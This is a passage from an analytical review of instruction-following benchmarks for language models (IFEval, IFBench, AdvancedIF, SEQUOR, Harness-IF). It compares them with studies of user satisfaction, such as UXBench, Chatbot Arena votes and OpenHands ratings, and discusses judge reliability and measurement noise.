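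When Lior and colleagues ranked the models separately on each type of constraint, the rankings mostly agreed. The exception was the ranking for roles, which agreed closely only with the one for tone and poorly with most others. Models did worst on length, especially exact numbers of words or syllables, and better on instructions about what to emphasize. A test made up largely of counting therefore concentrates on the constraints models do worst on, which are not the ones people ask for most.

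The best models failed at least one constraint in 25% to 30% of the real requests. Requests with more constraints failed more often because the model had to satisfy all of them at once. Its success rate on each individual constraint hardly changed with the number of constraints.

### Constraints that models haven't practiced

IFEval's 25 constraint types have been public since 2023, so developers can train on them. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model describes making training data from IFEval's list of constraints. They built IFBench to test whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the ones in IFEval.

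IFBench has 300 prompts, each of which adds one or two of 58 new constraint types to a real, unreleased request from WildChat. Some of the types came from asking people what they had tried with chatbots, and the researchers wrote others to test basic skills such as counting, copying and formatting. They kept only types that a short program could check, and people confirmed that each constraint suited its request.

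Models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, both scored below 50 on IFBench. Newer models have improved, but the gap remains. Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to the maximum on IFEval and scores 25 points lower on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval, meaning the models learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't prove this by itself, because they also chose difficult constraints for IFBench. One requires two statements for every question, another requires every few words to be in French, and a third requires every standard punctuation mark, including the rare interrobang (?!). A model that had never seen either test would probably do worse on IFBench.

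Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a model on IFEval's constraint types but with different numbers, such as training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the same numbers as the test or on a wider range that included them. In another, they added more and more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data, which raised IFEval scores but made less difference to IFBench scores. Training on the tested constraints therefore raises IFEval scores more than it improves the broader skill, but nobody knows how much of the gap for any particular commercial model comes from such training.

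IFBench is a better test of generalization, but it isn't much more realistic. Real users wrote its requests but didn't ask for the constraints, which Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge might seem "unnatural or contrived".

### Ten versions of the same request

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, kept IFEval's constraint types and changed the prompts instead. For each of the 541 originals, a language model wrote nine "cousins", three of each of these kinds:

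- A rephrasing has the same meaning in different words. A request for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words becomes one for a "blog-style article" of at least 400 words.
- A distractor adds a compatible constraint that isn't scored, such as separating paragraphs with a blank line.
- A reconfiguration changes the constraint or the task slightly, for example to "around 450 words".

A second model, which could see the code of the checking programs, filtered out faulty prompts. In trials, it caught more than 99% of deliberately broken prompts.

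The consistency measure, reliable@10, gives a model credit for a request only if it passes all ten versions. For *k* versions with answers *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, the score for one request is

$$\text{reliable@}k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_1, \dots, y_k \text{ all pass} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the model's result is the average over all 541. With one version, this is the ordinary IFEval score. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, including these four:

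| Model | Original prompt | Original and one rephrasing | Original and three rephrasings | All ten versions | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 90.4% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 89.6% | 88.9% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 53.0% | 48.4% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

Passing all ten versions of a prompt is harder than passing one, even if all ten are equally difficult, so the 61.8% drop doesn't mean that rewording a prompt makes Qwen3-0.6B fail 62% more often. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time, but it actually did so 78.4% of the time. Under the same assumption, Qwen3-0.6B would pass all ten less than 1% of the time. Both models do better than this because a model tends to handle all versions of some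 requests and struggle with others.

The second and third columns are more useful for someone who types a request once. By our calculation, a single rephrasing makes GPT-5, the best model, fail about 3% of the prompts it had passed, and Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest, about 18%. The models gave their most likely answer each time, so random variation between answers can't explain the change.

Distractors and reconfigurations caused more trouble than rephrasing, but they can also make the task harder. For example, "around 450 words" is a tighter limit than "at least 400". Each IFEval prompt tests only one length, but in a separate trial with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues asked for the same texts at 76 different lengths. Even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures.

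Some models ranked differently on consistency. Gemma 3 27B came 17th of 26 open models on IFEval but 7th when it had to pass all ten versions. The two rankings were still similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.89 by our calculation. The study therefore casts more doubt on whether a model scoring 96% will follow instructions 96% of the time in daily use than on IFEval's rough ordering of models. Like IFEval, the study doesn't measure whether the content is correct.

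### Conversations and standing instructions

IFEval prompts are single messages, but people often correct a chatbot or add conditions in later messages and expect it to remember them. AdvancedIF covers such conversations, as well as system prompts. Of its 1,645 prompts, 402 are single complex requests, 736 depend on earlier turns (about eight turns on average) and 507 depend on a system prompt (about eleven turns).

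In one example, the user asks the model to revise its earlier list of hikes in the Ozarks. The seven criteria include replacing two of the trails, ordering the hikes by duration and giving each time in hours and minutes. A judge must read the earlier answer to know whether the right trails were replaced.

He and colleagues report the share of answers that met every criterion. All the models in the table could reason before answering except GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode.

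| Model | Single complex request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% | 57.1% | 59.4% |

These models are about a year old or more, but the pattern is still informative. Every model did worse with earlier turns or a system prompt than with a single request. Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-4.1 on single requests but lost to it on system prompts. A company that uses a long system prompt could therefore choose the wrong model based on a test of single requests. Some of the drop may come from the number of criteria, which averaged about ten for prompts with a system prompt and about seven for single requests.

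He et al. also trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to satisfy rubrics. Its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but its IFEval score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%. A developer who checked only IFEval would have seen almost no improvement.

The same model went from 37.4% to 40.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of 273 conversations that average five turns and about 1,200 words. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), 113 of the conversations test whether the model uses information from earlier turns, and 69 test whether it keeps to an earlier instruction. Another 50 test whether it avoids contradicting itself, and 41 whether it edits the right version of a text. If a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a dessert without repeating the allergy, a good answer still has to leave out nuts. That is closer to an unstated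 expectation than anything in IFEval. Maverick scored about 90% on IFEval but failed most of these conversations, so a high IFEval score may not carry over to them.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that apply over many turns. It takes constraints from real Chatbot Arena conversations, such as "All responses must be snarky", and puts them into simulated 50-turn conversations. A language model invented the users and their questions. Some conversations have one constraint from the start. Others have three from the start, add new ones over time, or replace old ones with new ones.

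In a study of 11 models, the share of answers that complied with a single constraint fell by an average of 26% between the first turn of a conversation and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when constraints accumulated one by one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model in the study, lost up to 12% with a single constraint but 40% when constraints accumulated. When a new constraint replaced the old one, compliance returned to its first-turn level. The models could still follow new instructions late in a conversation, but they followed older ones less reliably.

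Few everyday chats reach 50 turns, so most people will see only the start of this decline. The "realistic" constraints came from real users, but Canaverde and colleagues removed those that make sense only for particular tasks. They also removed those on which their LLM judges often disagreed, including requests for a creative response or one that feels like talking to a child. Subjective requests that a program can't check are therefore under-represented here too.

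### Rules that a model would follow anyway

A model may satisfy a constraint by accident. If it normally answers in polite English, telling it to do so doesn't test whether it follows instructions. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to address this problem for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks. These agents read rules from several places, including the user's messages, a system prompt, tool descriptions, and files that a project's developers have written for them.

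The researchers surveyed such files in public software projects and built a library of 642 rules. They then created 60 realistic multi-turn tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. To find out what models do by default, they ran tasks with a rule left out and checked whether the agents broke it. Where that evidence wasn't available, they labeled the rule by judgment. A separate score, against-prior accuracy, counts only the rules that go against the default.

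All 12 models did worse on against-prior rules, which opposed their habits, than they did overall. Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. The difference for each model was between 3.6 and 7.4 points, with an average of 5.8. These differences understate the contrast because the overall score includes the against-prior rules, which make up about 52% of the verdicts. We calculate that models were about 12 points less accurate on against-prior rules than on all the other rules.

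People have the most reason to state a rule when the default isn't what they want, so against-prior accuracy is probably closer to what a user notices. But rules that oppose a model's habits may also be harder in themselves, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that successes on other rules were accidental. The correction also made little difference to the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first, and three pairs of neighboring models swapped places, though the data couldn't reliably separate any two neighbors even before the correction.

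### The cost of realism

More realistic constraints are harder to score. Even in Harness-IF, where many rules concern code, programs alone decided only about 13% of the verdicts. An LLM judge took part in the rest, so its mistakes affect the score.

The best evidence on those mistakes comes from Canaverde and colleagues. They had strong models write answers that deliberately met or broke a constraint, then asked four LLM judges to tell which was which. GPT-oss-120B, the judge they chose for SEQUOR, was right 93.6% of the time. It recognized 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers, so most of its mistakes were reports of violations that weren't there.

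Such errors add up when an answer must satisfy several constraints. If the judge's errors are independent, a perfect model would pass 88% of the time with one constraint but only about 69% with three. Part of SEQUOR's decline as constraints accumulate could come from the judge, though nowhere near all of the 63%. The judge may also be better than these figures suggest, because the researchers checked only some of the sample answers by hand and a few "compliant" ones may have broken their constraint. But deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental ones.

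Judges look less reliable when compared with human labels. He et al. measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true positives it finds, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On their rubrics, o3-mini, the judge for AdvancedIF, scored 0.723, and Llama 4 Maverick without special training scored 0.515. Their criteria are more varied than SEQUOR's, which had already passed a filter for agreement between judges.

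People don't always agree either. When Ferraz and colleagues built a set of 982 verdicts to test judges, they had to review 28.3% of them because two human labelers and two GPT-4 models didn't all agree. In the final version, 81.4% of the constraints counted as satisfied, so a judge that approved everything would have been 81.4% accurate. High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find violations. Ferraz and colleagues recommend GPT-4 Turbo, with written reasoning, as a reliable substitute for human labelers, but found the open models of the time much worse. Lior and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 as their judge because it agreed best with GPT-4o, but that agreement doesn't show that either model judges as people would.

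All these checks concern whether a judge applies a constraint correctly. Nobody appears to have tested whether higher scores on RealInstruct, WildIFEval, AdvancedIF, SEQUOR or Harness-IF go with more satisfied users. IFBench and MultiChallenge were compared with human votes in the comparison of ten chatbots, where both did poorly and neither separated the chatbots well. RealInstruct and WildIFEval both started from real conversations, which could support a better check, but both kept only the user's first message and discarded anything the user wrote after reading the answer.

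## What do users' reactions reveal that the tests miss?

Users' reactions suggest that most dissatisfaction comes from problems that instruction-following tests don't check. Hong and colleagues sorted 1,000 badly received answers from a Chinese AI assistant by what had gone wrong. Only 2.8% had broken an instruction or a required format, while 34.3% were too long or repetitive.

Those answers are part of UXBench, which researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Tencent, the assistant's developer, released in June 2026. It has 7,400 test cases from more than 70,000 logged interactions with users who agreed to share them. Unlike RealInstruct and WildIFEval, it labels answers as good or bad based on what people did after reading them.

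### How reactions become labels

Likes and dislikes are the clearest labels, but users gave only 65 dislikes in 40,000 conversations (0.16%), so Hong and colleagues also label answers by what users do next. Their rules classify a message as a repeat (10,337 cases) or a rephrasing (4,773) if its wording is very similar to the user's previous question, and as a complaint or dismissal if it matches a set phrase.

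A reply counts as a skim (756 cases) if it arrives within 30 seconds and too soon for the user to have read the answer at about 400 characters a minute, or 0.15 seconds per character. For answers longer than 200 characters, only the 30-second limit matters. The badly received answers averaged 836 characters, and reading one of that length within 30 seconds would require at least four times that reading speed.

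Repeats and rephrasings are harder to interpret, because people also ask again when they have changed their minds. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. They collected corrections, rephrasings and similar reactions from real English conversations and used a language model to label whether each would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model labeled 47.9% as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its labels. By that estimate, about half of the negative reactions reflected what one person wanted, so a different user might have been happy with the same answer.

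A user's wording doesn't always show whether they are dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) notes that, in a dataset of ChatGPT conversations, some messages are labeled dissatisfied while others with very similar content are not.

UXBench partly avoids this problem because its largest task uses only conversations in which the user gave explicit negative feedback. Language models proposed and rated the test cases, and the researchers dropped cases rated low for qualities such as credibility and severity. This filter probably removed many mislabeled cases, but it may also have removed failures that only the user could see.

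### Predicting, answering and recovering

In the first of UXBench's three tasks, a model reads a conversation and an answer and predicts whether the user reacted well or badly, with 1,000 cases of each. In the second, the model writes new answers to 4,900 requests that had led to a bad reaction. In the third, it replies to the complaints that end 500 conversations. No user saw the new answers in the second and third tasks. A grading model trained on users' likes and dislikes classified each one as good or not.

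Hong and colleagues tested 26 models, including these six:

| Model | Bad reactions recognized | New answers judged good | Replies to complaints judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.9% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.7% | 49.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.5% | 44.5% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.1% | 30.8% | 5.4% |

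Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the second task, with 57.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the third, with 12.8%. All 26 models were too optimistic when predicting reactions. DeepSeek V3, the most extreme, recognized 99.7% of the good reactions but only 11.6% of the bad ones. GPT-5.2 was the best at recognizing bad reactions but the second worst at writing good answers, so these seem to be different skills.

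Most replies to complaints began by apologizing to the user (about 46%) or agreeing with them (29%), while fewer than 4% went straight to the correction. One of those few opened with the normal weight range for an 11-year-old girl. According to Hong and colleagues, users who complain generally need a correction more than a further question. Instruction-following tests that use single prompts can't measure how a model responds to complaints, because they don't include any.

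Newer models tended to do better, but not reliably. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between release date and the share of good answers was 0.52, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.85. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that greater capability alone doesn't guarantee a good experience. They may be right, but release date is a poor measure of capability because companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. Without the lightweight models, the correlation was 0.48 and no longer statistically significant.

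### Can a trained model stand in for users?

The scores on the second and third tasks are only as reliable as the grading model. Tencent trained it from its Hunyuan model on about 17,000 answers that users had liked or disliked. On the first task, it predicted 77.2% of reactions correctly, slightly more than the best general model (75.3%), and identified 72.4% of the negative ones. Three people with years of experience in customer service tried 50 cases each and got between 66% and 74% right. The text of a conversation evidently doesn't contain everything that determines how the user reacts.

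Five human experts also compared pairs of answers for 30 randomly chosen requests. When the grader had judged one answer good and the other bad, the experts preferred the one it had judged good 83.3% of the time on average. This shows that the grader isn't arbitrary, but 30 requests are very few, and the experts hadn't made the requests themselves.

The grader's error rates also differ between tasks. On the first task, it rated 27.6% of badly received answers as good. At that rate, even a model whose every answer was bad would score 27.6% on the other tasks. Yet no model scored above 12.8% on replies to complaints, and GPT-5 mini scored only 24.0% on new answers. The grader must therefore rate bad answers as good less often on those tasks. Nobody knows whether users would judge these answers as strictly, because there are no real reactions to them, so the 12.8% is better evidence that the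 grader rejects most replies to complaints than that users would.

The most serious evidence against this kind of grader comes from its developers' follow-up, *UXBench Pro*, released in October 2026. It includes a test of graders on 800 pairs of answers for which logs record the user's preference. A grader similar to UXBench's in design, trained on single likes and dislikes, picked the preferred answer 52.75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about 3.5 points. A grader trained to compare two answers was right 76.9% of the time, and human annotators were right 82.7% of the time.

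That matters because UXBench ranks models by grading their different answers to the same requests. A consistent bias toward one style would skew the ranking, while random errors would mostly cancel out over 4,900 requests. The grader at least doesn't obviously favor its own family, since Tencent's Hunyuan 3 came tenth of 26.

General-purpose models are no more reliable as judges. When GPT-5.2 graded the same task, it ranked itself first and rated 78.3% of its own answers good, while Tencent's grader rated 30.8% of them good. In another test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback, then picked out the cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. In real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred that revision only 34% of the time when a large model wrote the revisions and 54% when a small one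 did. Human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on which real problems had been fixed. They mostly agreed with the verdicts on artificial errors, but even there the judge chose the fixed version of the large model's answers only 55% of the time.

The comparison with English benchmarks has the same limitation, because Tencent's grader scored those answers too. GPT-5.5 came second of nine models on AlpacaEval's prompts but tied for seventh on UXBench. Hong and colleagues present this gap as a sign that UXBench measures something different, but GPT-5.5 also came eighth on Arena-Hard's prompts. By our calculation, UXBench's ranking of the nine models has a rank correlation of 0.73 with Arena-Hard's, 0.60 with WildBench's and 0.49 with AlpacaEval's. Nine models are too few to tell these correlations apart, and language and subject matter could explain the differences as easily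 as user experience could.

### What UXBench implies about compliance scores

Hong and colleagues didn't compare their results with IFEval or IFBench, so the UXBench results don't show how well compliance scores predict its ranking. The scores and the ranking might agree closely across a wide range of models, since general ability helps with both.

UXBench does suggest that a model can score almost perfectly on IFEval and still disappoint people in many ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfies 96.3% of IFEval's prompts, but the grader rejected 43% of its answers on UXBench. Every UXBench request had already produced one bad reaction, so 43% isn't a normal failure rate. The same grader approved between 76% and 89% of Gemini's answers to prompts from the three English benchmarks.

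The true share of broken instructions is likely to be above 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 described what was wrong with each answer, and the researchers grouped the descriptions and checked them by hand. Each answer has only one listed cause, which the user never confirmed. If someone asked for a short reply and got a long one, the label could have been either verbosity or a broken instruction. Another 24.8% of the answers were incomplete, and some of those probably skipped something the user had explicitly requested.

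The low share of complaints about ignored instructions also comes from an assistant that presumably follows most simple instructions already. A model that ignored half of its instructions would get many more such complaints. The low share means that further gains in compliance would remove few of this assistant's failures, but users might still notice if compliance got worse.

Voters in RSI Arena usually chose the longer answer, but in UXBench the badly received answers were longer on average, at 836 characters compared with 748 for the well-received ones. Yet depth of knowledge and comprehensive detail were among the most common reasons for good reactions in UXBench, at 15.4% and 13.7%. Users seem to like detail when they need it and resent it otherwise. A test with a stated word limit checks whether a model can keep to a length, but most people leave the model to work out what length they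 want.

### The same answer for different people

*UXBench Pro* examines how much this depends on the user. Each of its 1,000 cases includes a profile of the person who made the request, covering age, region, education, life stage, the price of their device, how much they use AI and how often they click like or dislike. The developers inferred much of this from conversations and account data, so the profiles are rough.

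The clearest result comes from the 800 pairs with known preferences, 200 of which had a preferred answer that better suited the user's style. Without a profile of the user, 18 general-purpose models picked that answer 53.6% of the time on average, little better than guessing. With the profile, accuracy rose for all 18 and for Tencent's trained grader, by an average of 10.7 points. Profiles didn't help on average with pairs that depended on recognizing the user's current situation or underlying need, so they apparently matter most for judging how an answer is written.

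Seven assistants then answered all 1,000 requests twice, once with the profile and once without, and the trained grader compared the two versions. For people who often click both like and dislike, it picked the personalized version in 62.8% of comparisons, but for people who rarely click either, it did so in only 39.5%. The results varied much more between these groups of users than between work and leisure requests. But these are the grader's predictions of what each group would like, and there is little evidence to check them against for people who rarely click.

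### Three assistants with nearly the same rating

In surveys, people judge the whole product. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (March 2026), Awan, Munaf and Noor asked users of seven chat assistants to rate, from 1 to 5, each one they had used. They collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and used 237 for the main analysis.

| Assistant | Ratings | Average | 95% interval |
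|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The satisfaction ratings of the top three are statistically indistinguishable. Awan and colleagues suggest that once models are good enough, factors such as interface, price and content policy may matter more to users than small benchmark gains. That is plausible, but the survey can't establish it, because they didn't compare the ratings with any benchmark scores and the samples are too small to show that satisfaction is equal. By our calculation, the margin of error on the difference between Claude and ChatGPT is about ±0.35 points, which is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini.

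A five-point scale also compresses differences, as Awan and colleagues acknowledge. If most people are fairly satisfied with everything they use, the averages will cluster just below 4. About 80% of the respondents used AI daily, and people who strongly dislike an assistant may have stopped using it before the survey.

A high average satisfaction rating can also hide many failed tasks. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had 26 college students use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and report on conversations they thought worth reflecting on. The students described each conversation's purpose and how it went, and rated it from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.19, but in 23.1% of the 194 conversations analyzed, the student's rating or comments showed that they hadn't achieved their goal.

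Conversations with more than one exchange failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) also reports that satisfaction falls as coding conversations get longer. Length is probably more often a result of failure than a cause, since people who get what they need can stop after one answer. In UXBench too, the many repeated questions would look like heavy use to anyone who only counted messages.

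### Coding agents in daily use

The best comparison of user ratings with benchmark results comes from research with programmers. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) studied OpenHands, an open-source agent that writes and runs code, across more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. They randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the agent. Users could give a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent finished a piece of work.

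Only 1,747 sessions, or about 5%, had a rating. To use the others, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict ratings from 15 features, such as the tone and number of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded its code to the project. They then estimated the average satisfaction with each version as

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

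The first term is the average of the real ratings. The term in brackets is the difference between the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions, so if the model predicts ratings that are too high for both, the error cancels out. The weight λ is small when the predictions are poor. They were fairly poor here, correlating at only 0.29 with real ratings, but language models that judged whole sessions did worse. The method narrowed the margins of error by about 40% on average. It assumes that people who rate resemble those who don't. The two groups were similar on most features, though raters wrote more messages.

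Users rated the agent about 5% to 6% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a second trial, they rated it 7% to 8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven related benchmarks:

| Kind of work | GPT-5's lead in user ratings | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed automatic checks | +24.1% | +28.9% |
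| Fixing problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Writing tests | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | -4.6% | -0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | -6.1% | +15.8% |
| Online research | -7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing a program from scratch | -17.9% | +19.0% |

Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between the two columns, given as -0.18 in one place and -0.11 in another. We calculate a weak positive correlation, about 0.30, from the published figures. With seven kinds of work, and as few as 35 ratings for some of them, none of these correlations differs meaningfully from zero. A stronger finding comes from a randomized trial with real users, in which the model that won most of the benchmarks got lower ratings.

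These benchmarks test programming, but the study is also one of the few to examine instruction following and satisfaction in the same sessions. A language model checked the users' messages for signs that the agent had ignored an instruction and found them in 28.6% of rated sessions with GPT-5 and 34.6% with Claude Sonnet 4, a difference that could be chance. Users preferred Claude even though GPT-5 also had fewer signs of misunderstood intentions (18.1% against 27.7%) and unfinished work (34.6% against 45.9%).

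One explanation is that GPT-5's users gave up sooner. They sent an average of 13.5 messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude, and someone who leaves early has less time to point out a broken instruction. Fewer of GPT-5's sessions led to any uploaded code (45%, compared with 61% for Claude). The results therefore don't prove that GPT-5 followed instructions better, but they do show that anyone choosing a model by counting complaints about instructions would have picked the wrong one for these users. Both models date from 2025, so the ranking itself is out of date.

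### Five causes of dissatisfaction

Most of the failures in these studies fall into five groups. The table gives shares from the two studies that measured several of these groups, one using UXBench's 1,000 badly received answers and the other using 170 survey comments about the most frustrating limitation of chat assistants.

| Cause | UXBench | Consumer survey |
|---|---|---|
| Broken explicit instructions | 2.8% | 7.6% |
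| Misread intent | 11.5% | Not measured |
| Wrong content | 11.0% factual errors, 10.1% unreliable information | 22.4% invented facts, 4.7% poor reasoning |
| Manner | 34.3% verbosity, 2.0% wrong emotional tone | 7.6% verbosity, 5.9% repetition |
| Product features outside the model | 0.4% technical errors | 8.8% usage limits, 8.2% slow responses |

Some failures don't fit a single group. Incomplete answers, a quarter of UXBench's cases, can result from a broken instruction, a misread request or missing knowledge. In the survey, 15.3% of comments concerned refusals and content filters, and 10.0% concerned lost context, such as forgetting earlier instructions. Counting all the lost-context comments as broken instructions would raise the share of comments about broken instructions to 17.6%.

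The columns differ largely because UXBench recorded what was wrong with a single answer, whereas survey respondents said what bothered them most about chat assistants in general. People are more likely to remember an invented citation, even if it happens rarely, than one overlong reply. UXBench probably understates wrong content because users can't react to errors they don't notice. The survey shares are rough because Awan and colleagues sorted the comments themselves without an independent check.

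An instruction-following test directly measures only the first cause. Misread intent is harder to test because the answer may satisfy every word of the request. For example, an agent might rewrite a document when the user wanted a summary. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of models that people talk to aloud, misread intent made up 13.2% of 621 cases of dissatisfaction, close to UXBench's figure.

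The assistants' manner was an even larger problem in that study. At least one of three complaints about conversational quality, such as a robotic voice or reading out lists, appeared in 56.7% of the cases. Manner may also be harder to fix than wrong content. When the seven assistants in *UXBench Pro* wrote new answers to requests that had gone wrong, the grader accepted 54.8% of the new answers where the original problem was a factual error but only 32.8% where it was verbosity.

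Product features can matter to users before they read an answer. ChatGPT users in the survey rated the importance of its interface in their choice at 4.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.55 for answer quality. Developers who download models have other concerns. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 discussions about 38 models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, often giving a discussion more than one label. They applied 137 labels for access and licensing, 121 for getting a model to run and 30 for instruction following. Many discussions were neutral questions, so the counts only partly reflect what people disliked.

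## Are users' ratings a sound standard?

Blind votes rank models fairly consistently, but satisfaction scores shift with people's expectations, and neither reliably shows whether an answer is correct. A weak correlation between a compliance score and users' ratings may be due to problems with the ratings.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error in either of two measures makes the correlation between them look weaker than it is. Spearman, whose name rank correlation carries, published a formula for this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

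$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

A measure's reliability, as *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* defines it, is the share of the variation in its scores that doesn't come from measurement error.

Suppose compliance and quality have a true correlation of 0.8 across a set of answers, and the compliance scores have a reliability of 0.9. One person rates the quality of each answer, with a reliability of 0.3. Human raters agreed with each other about that well in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), where they graded images, messages and jokes that people had made with a chatbot. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.42. If ten people rated each answer, the reliability of their average would be about 0.81, and the observed correlation would rise to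 0.68.

Chatbot Arena averages far more than ten opinions. By our calculation, 3,000 votes give a model's rating a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. If the true ratings of a group of models have a standard deviation of 30 points, the reliability is about 0.96, but it falls to about 0.71 if the standard deviation is only 10 points. Noise in the votes is therefore a minor problem except among models that are nearly equal.

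Measurement error probably doesn't explain the weak correlation of 0.41 between IFEval and the Arena among the ten models that voters ranked highest. We estimate from the number of prompts that IFEval's reliability among those ten is about 0.75. If the reliability of the votes is 0.9, correcting for both raises the correlation only to about 0.5.

Single votes are much noisier than ratings. For *Search Arena*, a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, three experts judged 100 comparisons that users had already voted on and agreed with those users 68% of the time, excluding ties. People also sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants re-judged the same pairs of answers after three days. When they had originally called one answer only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded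 such judgments from later tests.

Averaging many votes cancels random errors but not errors that most voters make in the same direction. If most people overrate confident answers, a million votes will give a precise and reliable rating that is still biased toward them, and Spearman's formula won't correct that bias.

### Do individuals agree with the overall ranking?

A precise average may also describe few of the users whose ratings went into it. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 people who had each cast at least 25 votes in a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations. For each person, they ranked up to 20 models and compared that ranking with the overall one.

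Gârbacea and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.04 when they calculated the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. The correlation was 0.43 with the Elo system from chess, which started every model at 1,000 points and changed its rating by at most 32 points after each vote. They conclude that the overall ranking misrepresents most users.

There are too few data to support such a strong conclusion. Both calculations used the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 comes from the methods, not from people's tastes. These users asked 59 questions on average, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six comparisons per person. Bradley-Terry estimates are unreliable with so few comparisons. For example, if a model wins all of them, its estimated strength is infinite.

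Noise from the small number of comparisons lowers these correlations considerably, an effect called attenuation. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, then by our rough calculation a person who agreed completely with the overall ranking would still show a correlation of only about 0.6 after six comparisons per model. The gap between 0.6 and 0.43 could reflect some real differences in taste, which would be unsurprising given how much the users' topics and writing styles varied. But the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, and measuring it properly would take hundreds of votes from each person.

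### A standard that moves

Another problem with satisfaction scores is that people's standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Both models in every vote were fixed versions, either dated releases from the developer or models with public weights. The study left out names such as "gemini-pro" because a company can put a newer model behind the same name.

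It then compared each pair of models only with itself over time:

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}$$

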